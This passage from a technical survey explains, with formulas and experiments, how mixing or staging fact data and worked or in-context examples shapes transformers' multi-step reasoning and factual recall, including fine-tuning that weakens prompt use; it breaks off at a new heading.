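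Suppose Ann's assessor is Ben, Ben's trainer is Cara and Cara's neighbour is Dan. The prompt is "assessor, trainer, neighbour, Ann". A single-fact example trains the model only to answer "Ben". This teaches it one fact and the use of the first relation at the first step, but not how to use "trainer" and "neighbour". A multi-step example also trains it to answer "Cara" and then "Dan". To predict "Cara", the model must combine the latest entity, Ben, with the second relation in the list.

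Now suppose the fact about Ben's trainer is held out. In training, it appears only in single-fact examples that start with Ben and list "trainer" first, but at test time the model needs it at the second step. To answer correctly, the model must have learned the fact from those single-fact examples and learned to move on to the second relation from multi-step examples about other people.

### The best weight at the start of training

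To derive the best $\beta$, Huang and colleagues simplify the model to linear attention with a single number as output. They give each entity a code, with the codes evenly spaced between $-1$ and $1$, and the model's answer is the entity whose code is closest to its output. At step $\ell$ the output is

$$f_\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{L}C_{j\ell}\,w_{r_j}\,b_{r_j,e_{\ell-1}} .$$

The numbers $b_{r,e}$ form the stored table, with one entry per fact. The routing coefficient $C_{j\ell}$ sets how much step $\ell$ uses the $j$-th relation in the prompt. Each relation also has a scale $w_r$, which hardly changes early in training.

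Training starts with $b=0$, $w=1$, $C_{11}=1$ and every other routing coefficient at zero. The model therefore already uses the right relation at the first step, but it has learned no facts and outputs nothing at later steps. All the parameters then follow gradient flow on a squared-error version of the mixed loss.

The theorem also assumes that $M=N$ and that exactly one relation leads from any entity to any other. This makes a wrongly chosen relation uninformative on average. A separate team, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), had proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer can learn state tracking with written steps. Under a similar condition, their model also solved much longer chains than those in training.

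At first, only the table can learn, because the gradient for the routing contains $b$, which is zero. Write $y_a$ for the code of the correct outcome of fact $a$. To leading order, the table entries after time $t$ are

$$b_a\approx\frac tD\Big[\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{pL}\Big]y_a\ \text{ (covered)},\qquad b_a\approx\frac tD\,\beta\,y_a\ \text{ (held out)} .$$

Multi-step examples train the table only through their first step, which has weight $1/L$. They cover only a fraction $p$ of the facts, so each covered fact appears $1/p$ times as often as it would with full coverage.

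Once the table is no longer empty, multi-step examples start to train the routing for later steps. With $\nu\approx1/3$ for the average of $y_a^2$, the coefficient that picks the correct relation grows as

$$C_{\ell\ell}\approx\frac{(1-\beta)\,\nu\,t^2}{2LD}\Big[\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{pL}\Big],\qquad \ell\ge2 .$$

The table grows in proportion to $t$ and the routing in proportion to $t^2$, so this model also learns to use facts stored in its weights before it learns to use the prompt. But here the stored facts help it learn to use the prompt, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model stored facts slow that learning.

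At a later step, the output for a held-out fact is its table entry times the routing coefficient. The squared error on held-out transitions at time $\tau$ is therefore

$$\mathcal E_H\approx\frac\nu2-\frac{\nu^2\tau^3}{2LD^2}\,g(\beta),\qquad g(\beta)=\beta\,(1-\beta)\Big[\beta+\frac{1-\beta}{pL}\Big].$$

The factor $\beta$ comes from storing the held-out fact and $1-\beta$ from training the routing. The bracket measures how well the model has stored the covered facts, from which it learns the routing. With only one kind of example, $g$ is zero and the model makes no progress on held-out transitions. The maximum of $g$ is at

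$$\beta^*=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=pL=(1-q)L .$$

Huang and colleagues prove that, for fixed $L$, $p$ and $\tau$, the true optimum differs from this value by an amount of order $1/N$ with high probability over the choice of held-out facts. The formula gives these best weights on single facts:

| Chain length | 10% held out | 50% held out | 90% held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 50% | 37% |
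| 4 | 62% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 | 64% | 62% | 47% |

Without the bracket, the best weight would always be 50 per cent. In a longer chain, the first step has a smaller share of the loss, so multi-step examples do less to store facts and single-fact examples need more weight. The best weight rises with chain length, towards a limit of two thirds.

A larger held-out share has the opposite effect because it concentrates the multi-step examples on fewer facts, which the model then stores faster. The model has less need of single-fact examples to store those facts, so more weight can go to training the routing. Held-out facts appear only in single-fact examples, and holding out more of them does not change how often each one appears there.

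Length affects the best weight only because the multi-step loss is averaged over its $L$ predictions. If the loss were summed, the same derivation would give a best weight that depends only on coverage and never exceeds one half. Averaging makes sense when the budget counts predictions or tokens, because a long worked example then uses more of it, but makes less sense when the budget counts examples.

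The theorem also describes a very early moment in training. With 64 entities and 64 relations, chains of length 3, 30 per cent of facts held out and $\tau=1$, the leading term lowers the held-out error by about one part in a billion. The output is still so close to zero that the model would predict one of the two middle entities at every held-out step. In that case, the proof's explicit constants guarantee the result only above roughly five million entities, though they are probably very loose. The theorem identifies the mixture with the fastest start, which need not be the most accurate one later.

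### The same trends in a softmax network

The experiments used a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, a nonlinear feed-forward layer and cross-entropy loss. The world had 64 entities and eight relations, each a random permutation of the entities, for a total of 512 facts. This breaks the balance assumption, since each entity leads to at most eight others in one step. Training lasted 4,000 updates of 256 examples, with three random seeds per setting. If half the examples are single facts, each fact appears on its own about 1,000 times, so these runs go far beyond the phase the theorem covers.

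On chains with held-out facts, mixtures gave more accurate final answers than either kind of example alone. The best share of single facts generally rose with chain length and fell as more facts were held out, as the formula predicts. Chains of length 3 and 4 with 30 per cent of the facts held out did not follow the second trend. In those cases several mixtures scored almost equally well, and with three seeds, chance could easily decide which scored highest.

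The experiment is reasonable evidence for the two trends, but it does not test the percentages in the formula. It also does not show that the trends have the same cause in both models, because the softmax network had long since learned both the facts and the routing to a useful degree.

### Multi-step questions in English

Huang and colleagues then wrote the task in English, with 32 people, 32 relations and 1,024 facts. A single-fact document states one relationship. In a worked example, the question is who you reach from a given person by following two, three or four relations, and the solution has a sentence for each step before the answer. They trained a six-layer transformer with 12 million parameters from scratch, again with three seeds.

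In every setting, training on a mixture of single-fact documents and multi-step examples worked better than training on either alone. The best mixture for four-step questions contained more single-fact documents than the best mixture for two- or three-step questions. Holding out more facts lowered the best accuracy, and generally narrowed the range of good mixtures or moved it towards fewer single facts. The worked solutions use the same wording as the single-fact documents, which probably makes transfer easier than in the symbolic task. Once the model has written "Ben's trainer is", it only has to finish a sentence it has seen before.

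Experiments on a larger model also show that facts or skills practised alone can work inside longer chains. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. In each run, one operation appeared only in single-step examples. The model's accuracy on nine-step problems was still 67 to 87 per cent when it wrote out the steps. When reversal was the operation limited to single-step examples, accuracy was 87 per cent with written steps and 6 per cent without them.

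These operations are rules that apply to any string, so the model did not need to look up a separate fact for each case. Qwen3-4B could probably also chain steps before this training. After fine-tuning on single steps alone, it solved 92 per cent of three-step problems but only 22 per cent of nine-step ones. In the one-layer theory, training on single facts alone teaches no chaining.

Written steps matter even more when the model has to recall facts about particular people. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some people also appeared in two-step statements, and the rest only in single facts. The models had to answer questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" without first naming the friend.

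For people who had appeared in two-step statements, accuracy on new two-step questions reached 76 per cent with the best training format. For the others it stayed at 1 to 2 per cent in all nine formats, although in some formats the model answered up to 97 per cent of single-fact questions about them. This is probably because the model must find the friend in its early layers and look up the birthday in later ones, and training on single facts does not require it to store birthdays in those later layers. When the model writes the friend's name first, it can look up the birthday from that name, just as it does for a single fact. The mixture law assumes written steps, so it gives no reason to expect a better ratio to fix this failure.

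### Mathematical text and the timing of reasoning data

The last experiments replace facts with ordinary mathematical writing. Huang and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open language model, on 10 billion tokens from FineMath, which is general mathematical text from the web, and a part of MathLake that consists of problems with worked solutions. They measured the cross-entropy loss on solutions to GSM8K problems. The number of passes in the table follows from MathLake's size of 277 million tokens.

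| Share of MathLake | Passes through MathLake | Loss on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 1.613 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 1.608 |
| 50% | 18 | 1.768 |
| 100% | 36 | 7.513 |

A small share of worked solutions clearly helps. The poor results at high shares probably come more from repetition than from missing facts. Training on MathLake alone clearly led to overfitting, with the training loss falling to 0.2 while the loss on GSM8K rose throughout.

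The researchers also varied how much of MathLake was available and compared its easier half with its harder half, whose solutions tend to be longer. The best ratio shifted in ways they consider consistent with the theorem. This support is weak because FineMath is not a list of the facts that MathLake's solutions use, and the researchers compared only three ratios. A smaller pool also meant more repetition, since all runs at a given ratio used the same number of MathLake tokens.

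In a separate set of runs, the researchers kept MathLake at 20 per cent of all tokens, but in some runs they trained on FineMath alone before adding it. The final loss was 1.744 when MathLake was included from the first of 10,000 steps. It rose slightly to 1.754 with a delay of 2,000 steps and 1.771 with 4,000, then more steeply to 1.853 with 6,000 and 2.411 with 8,000.

Delaying the reasoning data never helped, and the researchers recommend mixing it in from the start. The evidence against a short delay is weak because the differences are small. The run with the longest delay fit all its MathLake data into the last 2,000 steps, with no FineMath left in the mixture, so its poor result may come from the abrupt change of data as well as the late start. These runs do not test the different schedule of training on facts first and in-context examples second.

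### Several data sources without stored facts

*How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) presents a different theory of data mixtures, for tasks with no table to memorise. It analyses a one-layer transformer that learns regression from several sources. Each prompt contains $n_c$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a number $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. The rule that links inputs to numbers depends on a task vector, which changes with every prompt. The sources can differ in their inputs, task vectors, rules and noise.

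Linear attention reduces the prompt to a matrix $H$, and a feed-forward part with two layers of weights, $F$ and $w$, and $k$ hidden units makes the prediction:

$$H=x\Big[\tfrac1{n_c}\sum_i y_ix_i^\top,\ \ \tfrac1{n_c}\sum_i y_i^2\Big],\qquad \hat y=\frac1{\sqrt k}\,w^\top\sigma\big(F\,\mathrm{vec}(H)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(H)$ lists the entries of $H$ as one vector and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training takes one gradient step on $F$ and then fits $w$ on fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

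Demir and Doğan prove that replacing $\sigma$ with a polynomial of finite degree plus noise does not change the in-context error in the limit of large models and datasets. In this limit, the prompt length grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, and the numbers of prompts and hidden units each grow in proportion to $d^2$. The result covers mixtures of sources if the attention output varies equally in all but a few directions and has the same total variance for every source. It does not show how the error depends on the mixture or which mixture is best.

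They explored those questions by simulation, with two sources and $d=80$. The error, averaged equally over both sources, fell when more of the training data came from a source whose inputs or task vectors varied strongly in one direction. Reducing the noise in one source also lowered the error. A larger gradient step on $F$ helped only when the task vectors had such a direction. The simulations used steps of order $d^2$, slightly larger than the theorem allows, but the polynomial model still matched the transformer closely.

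Because every prompt has a new task vector, the weights can store only what the tasks have in common, such as the direction in which they vary most. The model never has to retrieve individual facts or use them in a chain of steps, so its results cannot show how to divide a training budget between facts and worked examples.

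## Training on facts first and on in-context examples second

A two-stage schedule can teach a model facts first and then a new way of using them. For one-layer transformers, theorists have proved that a second stage covering only some of the facts can make the rest usable in the new way. They have not proved that two stages work better than mixing the data, and mixing worked better in the closest experiments.

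In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) study prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the answer is "Greece". The prompt doesn't name the attribute, so the model has to infer from the examples that the attribute is the country, then recall the Parthenon's country from its weights. They call this contextual recall. It requires in-context learning for the type of attribute and in-weights learning for its value.

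### What training on facts alone achieves

The main experiments use 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. Each first-stage sequence describes one subject, like a short encyclopedia entry. It gives the subject, 80 filler tokens and an attribute, and repeats this pattern five times. The filler stands in for grammar, and each type of attribute has its own Markov chain for generating it. The order of the filler tokens therefore indicates which type of attribute comes next, much as "is located in" signals that a place will follow.

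A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this data well. It first learned to predict the right type of attribute and then the right value. But its accuracy stayed near zero on prompts made only of subject-attribute pairs. The network had stored the facts, but it relied on the filler to select which one to retrieve.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on such pairs, using half of the subjects. This took 2,000 steps, compared with 20,000 in the first stage. Afterwards the network also did well when the final subject came from the other half, whose facts it had not seen since the first stage. (Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect and make a model use its prompt less.)

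The second stage worked even when its format differed from the test's. In another run, the researchers put one to five filler tokens between each subject and its attribute, too few to reveal the type reliably. The network still learned to answer prompts with no filler and needed about as many fine-tuning subjects as before. Longer filler in the first stage improved the final result, as did filler that differed more between types.

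After fine-tuning, the second attention layer's output at the final subject depended mainly on the type of attribute. When the researchers gradually replaced this output with the average output for another type, the network's predictions shifted to that type. This is good evidence that the network uses a compact summary of the examples to choose which fact to retrieve.

### Two heads that combine a type with a subject

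For their theory, Vasudeva and colleagues use one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. They also replace the filler statistics with an explicit relation token that names the type. They write down weights that solve the first-stage task with two main heads:

- The relation head attends to the latest relation token and adds 1 to the logit of every value of that type.
- The subject head attends to the subject and subtracts 1 from the logit of every value that the subject does not have.

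For the Parthenon and the relation "country", the logits of four candidates are:

| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gothic | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A prompt made of examples contains no relation token, so the relation head spreads its attention evenly and outputs nothing. The subject head divides its attention among all the subjects in the prompt. Any value that these subjects don't all share gets a negative logit, while ordinary words have a logit of zero. The constructed model therefore fails on these prompts, as the trained network did.

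### The two fine-tuning steps

The fine-tuning theorem starts from these constructed weights. Each prompt has $n$ examples and a final subject, with a separator after every subject, for a total of $T=3n+2$ tokens. Attributes come in $L$ types, each with $U$ equally common values. Vasudeva and colleagues compute the average gradient over all prompts that use a chosen subset of the subjects.

In the first step, the subject head learns to attend to the final subject. This always helps predict the correct answer, while attending to another subject helps only if that subject has the same value, which has probability $1/U$. The gradient therefore raises the score of the final subject's position relative to the others, in proportion to $(1-1/U)/(n+1)$.

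The relation head cannot learn where to look yet, because its output is zero for every token in the prompt and moving its attention would not change the loss. Its output weights do receive a gradient, which links the tokens of the prompt to the correct answer. All the values in a prompt have the same type, so averaging over prompts gives

$$\Delta W_{OV}\approx\eta\,\frac{n}{LTU^2}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}v_\ell v_\ell^\top,\qquad v_\ell=\sum_{u\ \text{of type}\ \ell}E(u).$$

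Here $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. After this step, the token "Italy" raises the logit of every country equally. The update also links each fine-tuning subject to its own attributes, but these links have no effect once the head no longer attends to subjects.

In the second step, attending to the values in the prompt raises the correct logit, so the relation head's attention now gets a useful gradient and shifts from the subjects towards the values. Training follows the same order in the noisy recall task, where the output weights learn to copy before attention learns which tokens to attend to.

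If attention is then made infinitely sharp, the relation head attends only to the values in the prompt and supports all values of the same type. The subject head removes the values that the final subject lacks, so the correct answer has the highest logit for every subject, including those left out of fine-tuning.

### How much the theorem proves

The guarantee for held-out subjects comes mostly from the subject head. Its output weights store the facts about all subjects, and in the theorem's setup they stay fixed during fine-tuning. The relation head works only with attribute values, and the theorem assumes that every value appears in fine-tuning. A held-out subject is therefore a new combination of parts that the model already handles. This plausibly explains why fine-tuning on a few subjects can be enough, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training would leave the stored facts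 intact.

The theorem also needs a correction to gradient descent. Separators appear in every prompt, so the plain gradient would make the relation head link them to all attributes of every type. Vasudeva and colleagues remove this part of the update. With five examples and 32 values per type, their formulas imply that without the correction, the separator would attract attention about 38 times as strongly as a value in the prompt, although the separator carries no information about the type. Further training might fix this, but two plain gradient steps would not.

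"Perfect accuracy" here means only that the correct answer ranks first. Its logit exceeds those of the other values of the same type by exactly 1, so with 32 values its probability can't exceed 8 per cent.

To test the construction, the researchers trained a one-layer model with three heads from random weights, using the AdamW optimiser and without removing the separator. One head came to attend to subjects and another to relation tokens. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, the relation head attended to the values in the prompt instead, and the model generalised to the other subjects. This gives stronger evidence than the theorem does that training can find the solution. Some random seeds led to a different solution, in which the subject head raises the subject's own attributes instead of lowering the others.

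The experiment also falls outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the prompt to be at most two tokens longer than the filler, which was ten tokens long. Prompts with five examples have 17 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 12. Only prompts with three or fewer examples meet the condition.

Another experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning must cover the values. When the number of fine-tuning subjects was fixed at 32 or 64, accuracy on held-out subjects rose with the number of different values among the fine-tuning subjects. If each of 32 values belongs to eight of 256 subjects, 32 random subjects cover about two thirds of the values, while 128 cover nearly all.

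Coverage does not fully explain how well models generalise after fine-tuning. Models that learned 2,048 subjects in the first stage generalised worse than models that learned 256, although both recalled their facts perfectly. In the larger models, the heads matched the construction less closely. Models that recall facts equally well can therefore differ in how easily a second stage of training can use those facts. In the two-layer network, however, learning more subjects in the first stage improved generalisation.

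### When a value could belong to several relations

In the one-layer construction, "Italy" is always a country, so the relation head doesn't need to use the subject it belongs to. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* removes this shortcut. In its example, Boston is where Jack was born but also where Alice worked, so the model has to use each subject and value together.

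The prompt contains two pairs, $(s_1,a_1)$ and $(s_2,a_2)$, followed by a new subject. Write $v_1,\dots,v_4$ for the attention on these four tokens in order. The hardest relation to rule out is one that swaps the two answers. The fixed feed-forward layer squares its inputs, and the correct relation's lead over the swapped one is proportional to

$$(v_1-v_3)(v_2-v_4).$$

With equal attention, the lead is zero because the attention weights carry no information about which subject goes with which value. If attention is 0.4 on each token of one pair and 0.1 on each token of the other, the correct relation scores highest. Gradient descent starts from equal attention, where the two pairs are interchangeable, so the proof adds a small random disturbance that lets training shift attention toward one of them.

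After that, the model reaches at least 99 per cent accuracy. The number of fine-tuning prompts it needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of subjects. In experiments, eight prompts were often enough for the model to learn to identify the relation. This efficiency depends on giving the model the correct relation as an intermediate target during fine-tuning. Without that target, the model in the theorem cannot exceed one-third accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues' model gets no such target, but its task is easier because each value reveals its type.

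### How some facts unlock others

Xu and Chen (2025) analyse both stages of training in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, so their second stage starts from weights learned in the first. Their one-layer transformer has attention followed by a nonlinear feed-forward layer. The second stage uses questions instead of in-context examples, so it tests access to stored facts rather than contextual recall.

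A first-stage sentence contains a context token, an ending token, a subject, a relation phrase and an answer. All facts concern one relation, which has $R$ equivalent phrasings, such as "was born in" and "comes from". Frequent facts appear with $K$ different phrases and rare ones with a single phrase. A question consists of a subject and a format token $p$, with no relation phrase. Fine-tuning covers $n$ of the frequent facts, and the test covers all other facts, including the rare ones.

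In the first stage, attention learns within two steps to ignore the context token, which has a much larger embedding than the other tokens. It gives the subject and the phrase similar weight. The feed-forward layer then stores the facts. Xu and Chen prove that the training loss comes close to its minimum under a schedule of three learning rates. Attention changes early here because the first learning rate and the irrelevant context token's embedding are both large. It learns to filter out noise, not to copy from the prompt.

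At the start of fine-tuning, the model tends to predict a relation phrase instead of the answer after a subject and $p$, because a relation phrase followed the subject in every first-stage sentence. The first fine-tuning gradient corrects this. Its effect through $p$ is of order $1/R$ on each phrase and only $1/n$ on each answer. If $n$ is much larger than $R$, the model mainly learns not to predict phrases after $p$, and the answer it has already linked to the subject can then become its top prediction.

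Xu and Chen describe the format token as a trigger for stored relation features. The signs of their gradients suggest, more specifically, that each fine-tuning fact suppresses only the phrases the model expects after that fact's subject. This also explains why coverage matters. If a phrase from a held-out fact appears in no fine-tuning fact, the model may still answer the held-out question with that phrase.

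With enough fine-tuning facts, the share of wrong answers on the held-out facts satisfies

$$\text{error}\le R\exp\!\Big(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\Big).$$

With 30 phrases in all and five per fact, the bound reaches 1 per cent at about 580 fine-tuning facts. With 60 phrases it takes about 2,500. If each fact had only one of the 30 phrases, it would take about 14,400. Wording each fact in several ways in the first stage therefore greatly reduces the number of fine-tuning facts needed. When $nK/R$ is below a certain constant, the theorem gives a minimum error rate that more fine-tuning on the same facts may not remove. The model has stored the facts but may still answer wrongly, and Xu and Chen suggest this as a simple mechanism for hallucination.

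The bound is probably very loose. A simple count of coverage suggests that fewer facts are needed. If each fact appears with $K$ of $R$ phrases, $n$ facts miss a given phrase with probability $(1-K/R)^n$. For 40 facts with five of 30 phrases each, the expected number of missed phrases is only 0.02. In one experiment with 30 phrases, accuracy on held-out facts was 38 per cent after fine-tuning on ten facts and 100 per cent after 40. Rank-one updates did almost as well, although the theorem requires far more data for them.

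Too much fine-tuning can undo the benefit. The small effect of $p$ on the answers grows with every step, until the format token pushes the model toward answers from the fine-tuning set. Accuracy on other facts may then fall, as it did in some of the experiments, so stopping early helps.

Experiments on larger models agree with the direction of the theory. GPT-2, trained from scratch on films and their directors, correctly answered more questions about unseen films when the first stage used more phrases and the second stage covered more facts. Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered 26.4 per cent of questions about capitals after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9 per cent after fine-tuning on places with few. The Llama comparison is weaker evidence because page views are only a rough guide to how many different ways the training text states a fact.

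The proof requires orthogonal embeddings whose dimension, with other settings fixed, grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of facts. Real models store far more facts than they have dimensions. Xu and Chen also found that a model without a feed-forward layer could not learn 1,000 facts with 50-dimensional embeddings. Vasudeva and colleagues' attention-only model learned its facts, but it gave every token its own dimension. Whether a model needs a feed-forward layer may therefore depend on how many facts it must store relative to its embedding dimension.

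### Staged against mixed training

Neither theorem compares training in two stages with training on a mixture, and Vasudeva and colleagues leave mixed training and other orders of data to future work. The clearest comparison is an experiment on three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025). They invented biographies of 10,000 people and wrote questions about all of them. Some models learned all the biographies before they saw any questions, while others saw both in random order. All the models were trained on questions about only 5,000 of the people and tested on questions about the other 5,000.

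Mixed training beat staged training by more than 38 percentage points. Both groups of models had learned the biographies and could answer the questions used in training, so they differed in how well they retrieved facts for unfamiliar questions. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li with a larger difference, 88.6 per cent for mixed training and 9.7 per cent for staged training.

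They propose that mixing makes the model store a fact in a form it can retrieve from a question, which supplies only the person and the type of attribute. When the researchers cut a biography down to those two items, the mixed model kept 82 per cent of its accuracy on one attribute, the person's job. The staged model kept 48 per cent, so it depended more on the rest of the biography. During mixed training, the gradients from a biography and from a matching question also pointed in similar directions.

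The evidence that this alignment causes the difference is less convincing. The researchers compared the model's internal states in a subspace they had chosen partly because states there agreed when recall succeeded and differed when it failed, so a strong link between agreement and success in that subspace is unsurprising. The test with shortened biographies does not have this problem.

These results are consistent with Xu and Chen's theorem, under which staged training works if each fact appears in enough different wordings during the first stage. Zhang and colleagues gave each person a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, which is probably close to the worst case for staging. More varied biographies might narrow the gap between staged and mixed training. There is no corresponding theorem for mixed training, so Xu and Chen's result cannot be used to predict whether any gap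 would remain.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) adds evidence that conditions during storage affect later retrieval. The researchers kept the training sentences the same but, while a model learned each fact, shifted its internal state towards the state that another wording of the request produces. With the shift removed, the model retrieved the facts more accurately, even when the request used a wording that had not been used for the shift. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random shift also improved accuracy, but a shift towards another wording improved it by a further 27 percentage points. Mixed training may work partly because questions change how the model processes biographies while it is still storing them.

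All these comparisons use questions that name the attribute. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on contextual recall, where the second kind of data consists of examples.

### Whether the order itself matters

A staged schedule and a mixture can differ in more than order, for example in how often the model revisits the facts. To isolate the effect of order, a theorem would have to compare training on facts first with training on in-context examples first, using the same examples and number of steps. No one-layer theorem seems to make this comparison, so there is no proof that either order is better.

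The gradients suggest that whether training on facts first helps depends on the task. In contextual recall, the subject head learns where to attend only because its output weights already store facts. If those weights were zero, in-context examples would give its attention no gradient, just as an empty table prevents the model from learning routing in the state-tracking task. This favours learning some facts early, though training on a mixture of facts and in-context examples would also provide them. In Nguyen and Reddy's labelling task, memorising labels first should instead hinder copying, because it removes the error that attention needs to learn to copy.

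Experiments on larger models provide some evidence for starting with in-context data. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) selected 1.2 billion tokens of text that gives practice in matching and copying earlier tokens, and moved this text to the start of training without changing the total set of training text. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters then matched the ordinary run's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But the rest of the data was ordinary text, so the experiment did not compare in-context examples with facts.

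The same team trained a 350-million-parameter model in three stages: reading from context, storing facts, and choosing between the two sources. Training the model to read from context early on helped it learn facts later. The control runs replaced a stage with other data but did not reverse the order, so they show that the early stage helped but don't show whether it had to come first.

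## Fine-tuning that makes a model use the prompt less

In Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments, a second stage of training trained a model to use the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. After Gemini Nano 1 memorised a few cities during fine-tuning, it sometimes ignored a different city in the prompt. Two papers from 2024 use a one-layer transformer to explain this effect. In one, the model stops using the name in a question and gives a stock answer. In the other, it uses the name but gives little weight to a passage that contradicts what it has stored.

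### Little-known facts and stock answers

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studies questions like "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" The model has to take the name from the prompt and the occupation from its weights. In the paper's one-layer version, a first-stage sequence consists of a subject, a relation and an answer. A question keeps the subject $s$ but replaces the relation with a new token $r$, which stands for the wording of the question. The fine-tuning data contains only facts that also appear in the first stage.

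There is no feed-forward layer, and the value matrix stores the facts. Let $v(x)$ be the logits that token $x$ would produce if it received all the attention, and let $a$ be the share of attention on the subject:

$$\xi=a\,v(s)+(1-a)\,v(r),\qquad a=\frac{e^{u_s}}{e^{u_s}+e^{u_r}} .$$

Here $u_s$ and $u_r$ are the attention scores of the two tokens. A fact's salience, $S=v_y(s)$, is the logit that the subject gives to the correct answer $y$. Ghosal and colleagues prove that salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appeared in the first stage, provided the subject doesn't appear too often in other facts.

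Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which a training step moves the scores:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_s}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_r}=a(1-a)\sum_k\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-p_k\big)\big(v_k(s)-v_k(r)\big).$$

Attention moves towards the subject if the sum is positive and towards the question token if it is negative. The step changes both scores by the same amount, but $u_s$ affects only questions about this subject, while $u_r$ affects every question with the same wording. Changes to $u_r$ therefore accumulate over the whole fine-tuning set.

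Suppose the only occupations are actor and chemist, and fine-tuning has already made the question token favour "actor" by a logit of 2. For an actor whose fact has salience $S$, the sum is $(1-p_y)(S-2)$, so the example increases attention to the subject only if $S$ is above 2. With equal attention, the sum is $-0.18$ for $S=1$ and $+0.07$ for $S=6$. The well-known actor has the smaller effect because the model already answers that question almost perfectly. For a chemist, the sum is $(1-p_y)(S+2)$, which is always positive, so the only harmful facts in this example are little-known ones with the usual answer.

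Once attention has moved to the question token, the model answers correctly about a chemist only if $aS>2(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of attention on the subject and $S$ is the fact's salience. It gets a fact with salience 3 wrong when less than 40 per cent of the attention is on the subject, and a fact with salience 6 wrong below 25 per cent. The model therefore gets little-known facts wrong first. The value matrix still holds both facts even when the model gets them wrong.

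The stock answer is a distributional association. It can form quickly because the question token is the same in every example, like the trigger in Chen and colleagues' recall task, while each subject appears in only a few examples.

At the start of fine-tuning, the question token is new and favours no answer. The theorem describes a single step from given weights and doesn't prove that training on little-known facts reaches the point where attention shifts away from the subject. In a simulation of the one-layer model, however, attention to the last token rose to nearly 100 per cent during fine-tuning, and accuracy fell steeply.

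### Well-known against little-known facts

Ghosal and colleagues tested the account on Llama-2-7B using PopQA, a set of factual questions. They took the questions about countries, sports and occupations, kept only those with the most common answer for each relation (USA, soccer and actor), and split these by the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. Then they fine-tuned one model on each half and tested both on questions with other answers.

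The model fine-tuned on well-known subjects scored 44.5 per cent and the one fine-tuned on little-known subjects scored 37.4 per cent, up from 20.1 per cent before fine-tuning. The two halves of the training data had the same relations and answers, so the difference is good evidence that the model's familiarity with the facts matters. The model trained on little-known subjects also attended less to the subject in most layers. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the one trained on little-known subjects did worse on less popular ones, as the salience threshold predicts.

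Each relation had a single answer in this fine-tuning data, so a stock answer could solve every training question, which is the best possible setting for the shortcut. Ordinary question sets have more varied answers, which should make the shortcut less effective, but fine-tuning on well-known facts still gave an advantage of about six points on the full PopQA and four on EntityQuestions. The two halves in those comparisons may also differ in their relations and answers.

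Xu and Chen attribute a similar advantage for popular places to varied wording, but Wikipedia popularity can't separate this from the effect of repetition. In Ghosal and colleagues' synthetic data, where each fact has only one wording, fine-tuning on the most frequent facts still improved accuracy by 10 per cent over fine-tuning on the least frequent. The gap narrowed with longer first-stage training, which suggests that it comes mainly from facts the model has seen only a few times.

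### Examples that need the prompt and examples that don't

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, put the answer itself into the prompt. A context token $c$ comes before the subject and the relation, as in "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", and the correct answer is always $c$. Their fine-tuning data contain two kinds of example:

- In a prompt-dependent example, the weights hold no answer for the subject, so only the context token helps.
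- In a redundant example, the model has already stored the answer, and the subject favours it more strongly than the context token does.

The gradient has the same form as before. With $a$ now the share of attention on the context token and the rest on the subject,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_c}=a(1-a)\sum_k\big(\mathbb 1\{y=k\}-p_k\big)\big(v_k(c)-v_k(s)\big).$$

This is positive for prompt-dependent examples and negative for redundant ones. All context token embeddings share one direction and all subject embeddings share another, so what attention learns from one example also applies to the others.

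The theorem keeps the value matrix fixed. It assumes that attention is initially split equally between context and subject, and that the data contain at least as many prompt-dependent examples as redundant ones. Under these assumptions and some symmetry conditions, there is a learning rate at which the first step moves attention to the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, the model's preference for the prompt's answer therefore rises after the first step and falls after the second. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion.

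### A batch of two examples

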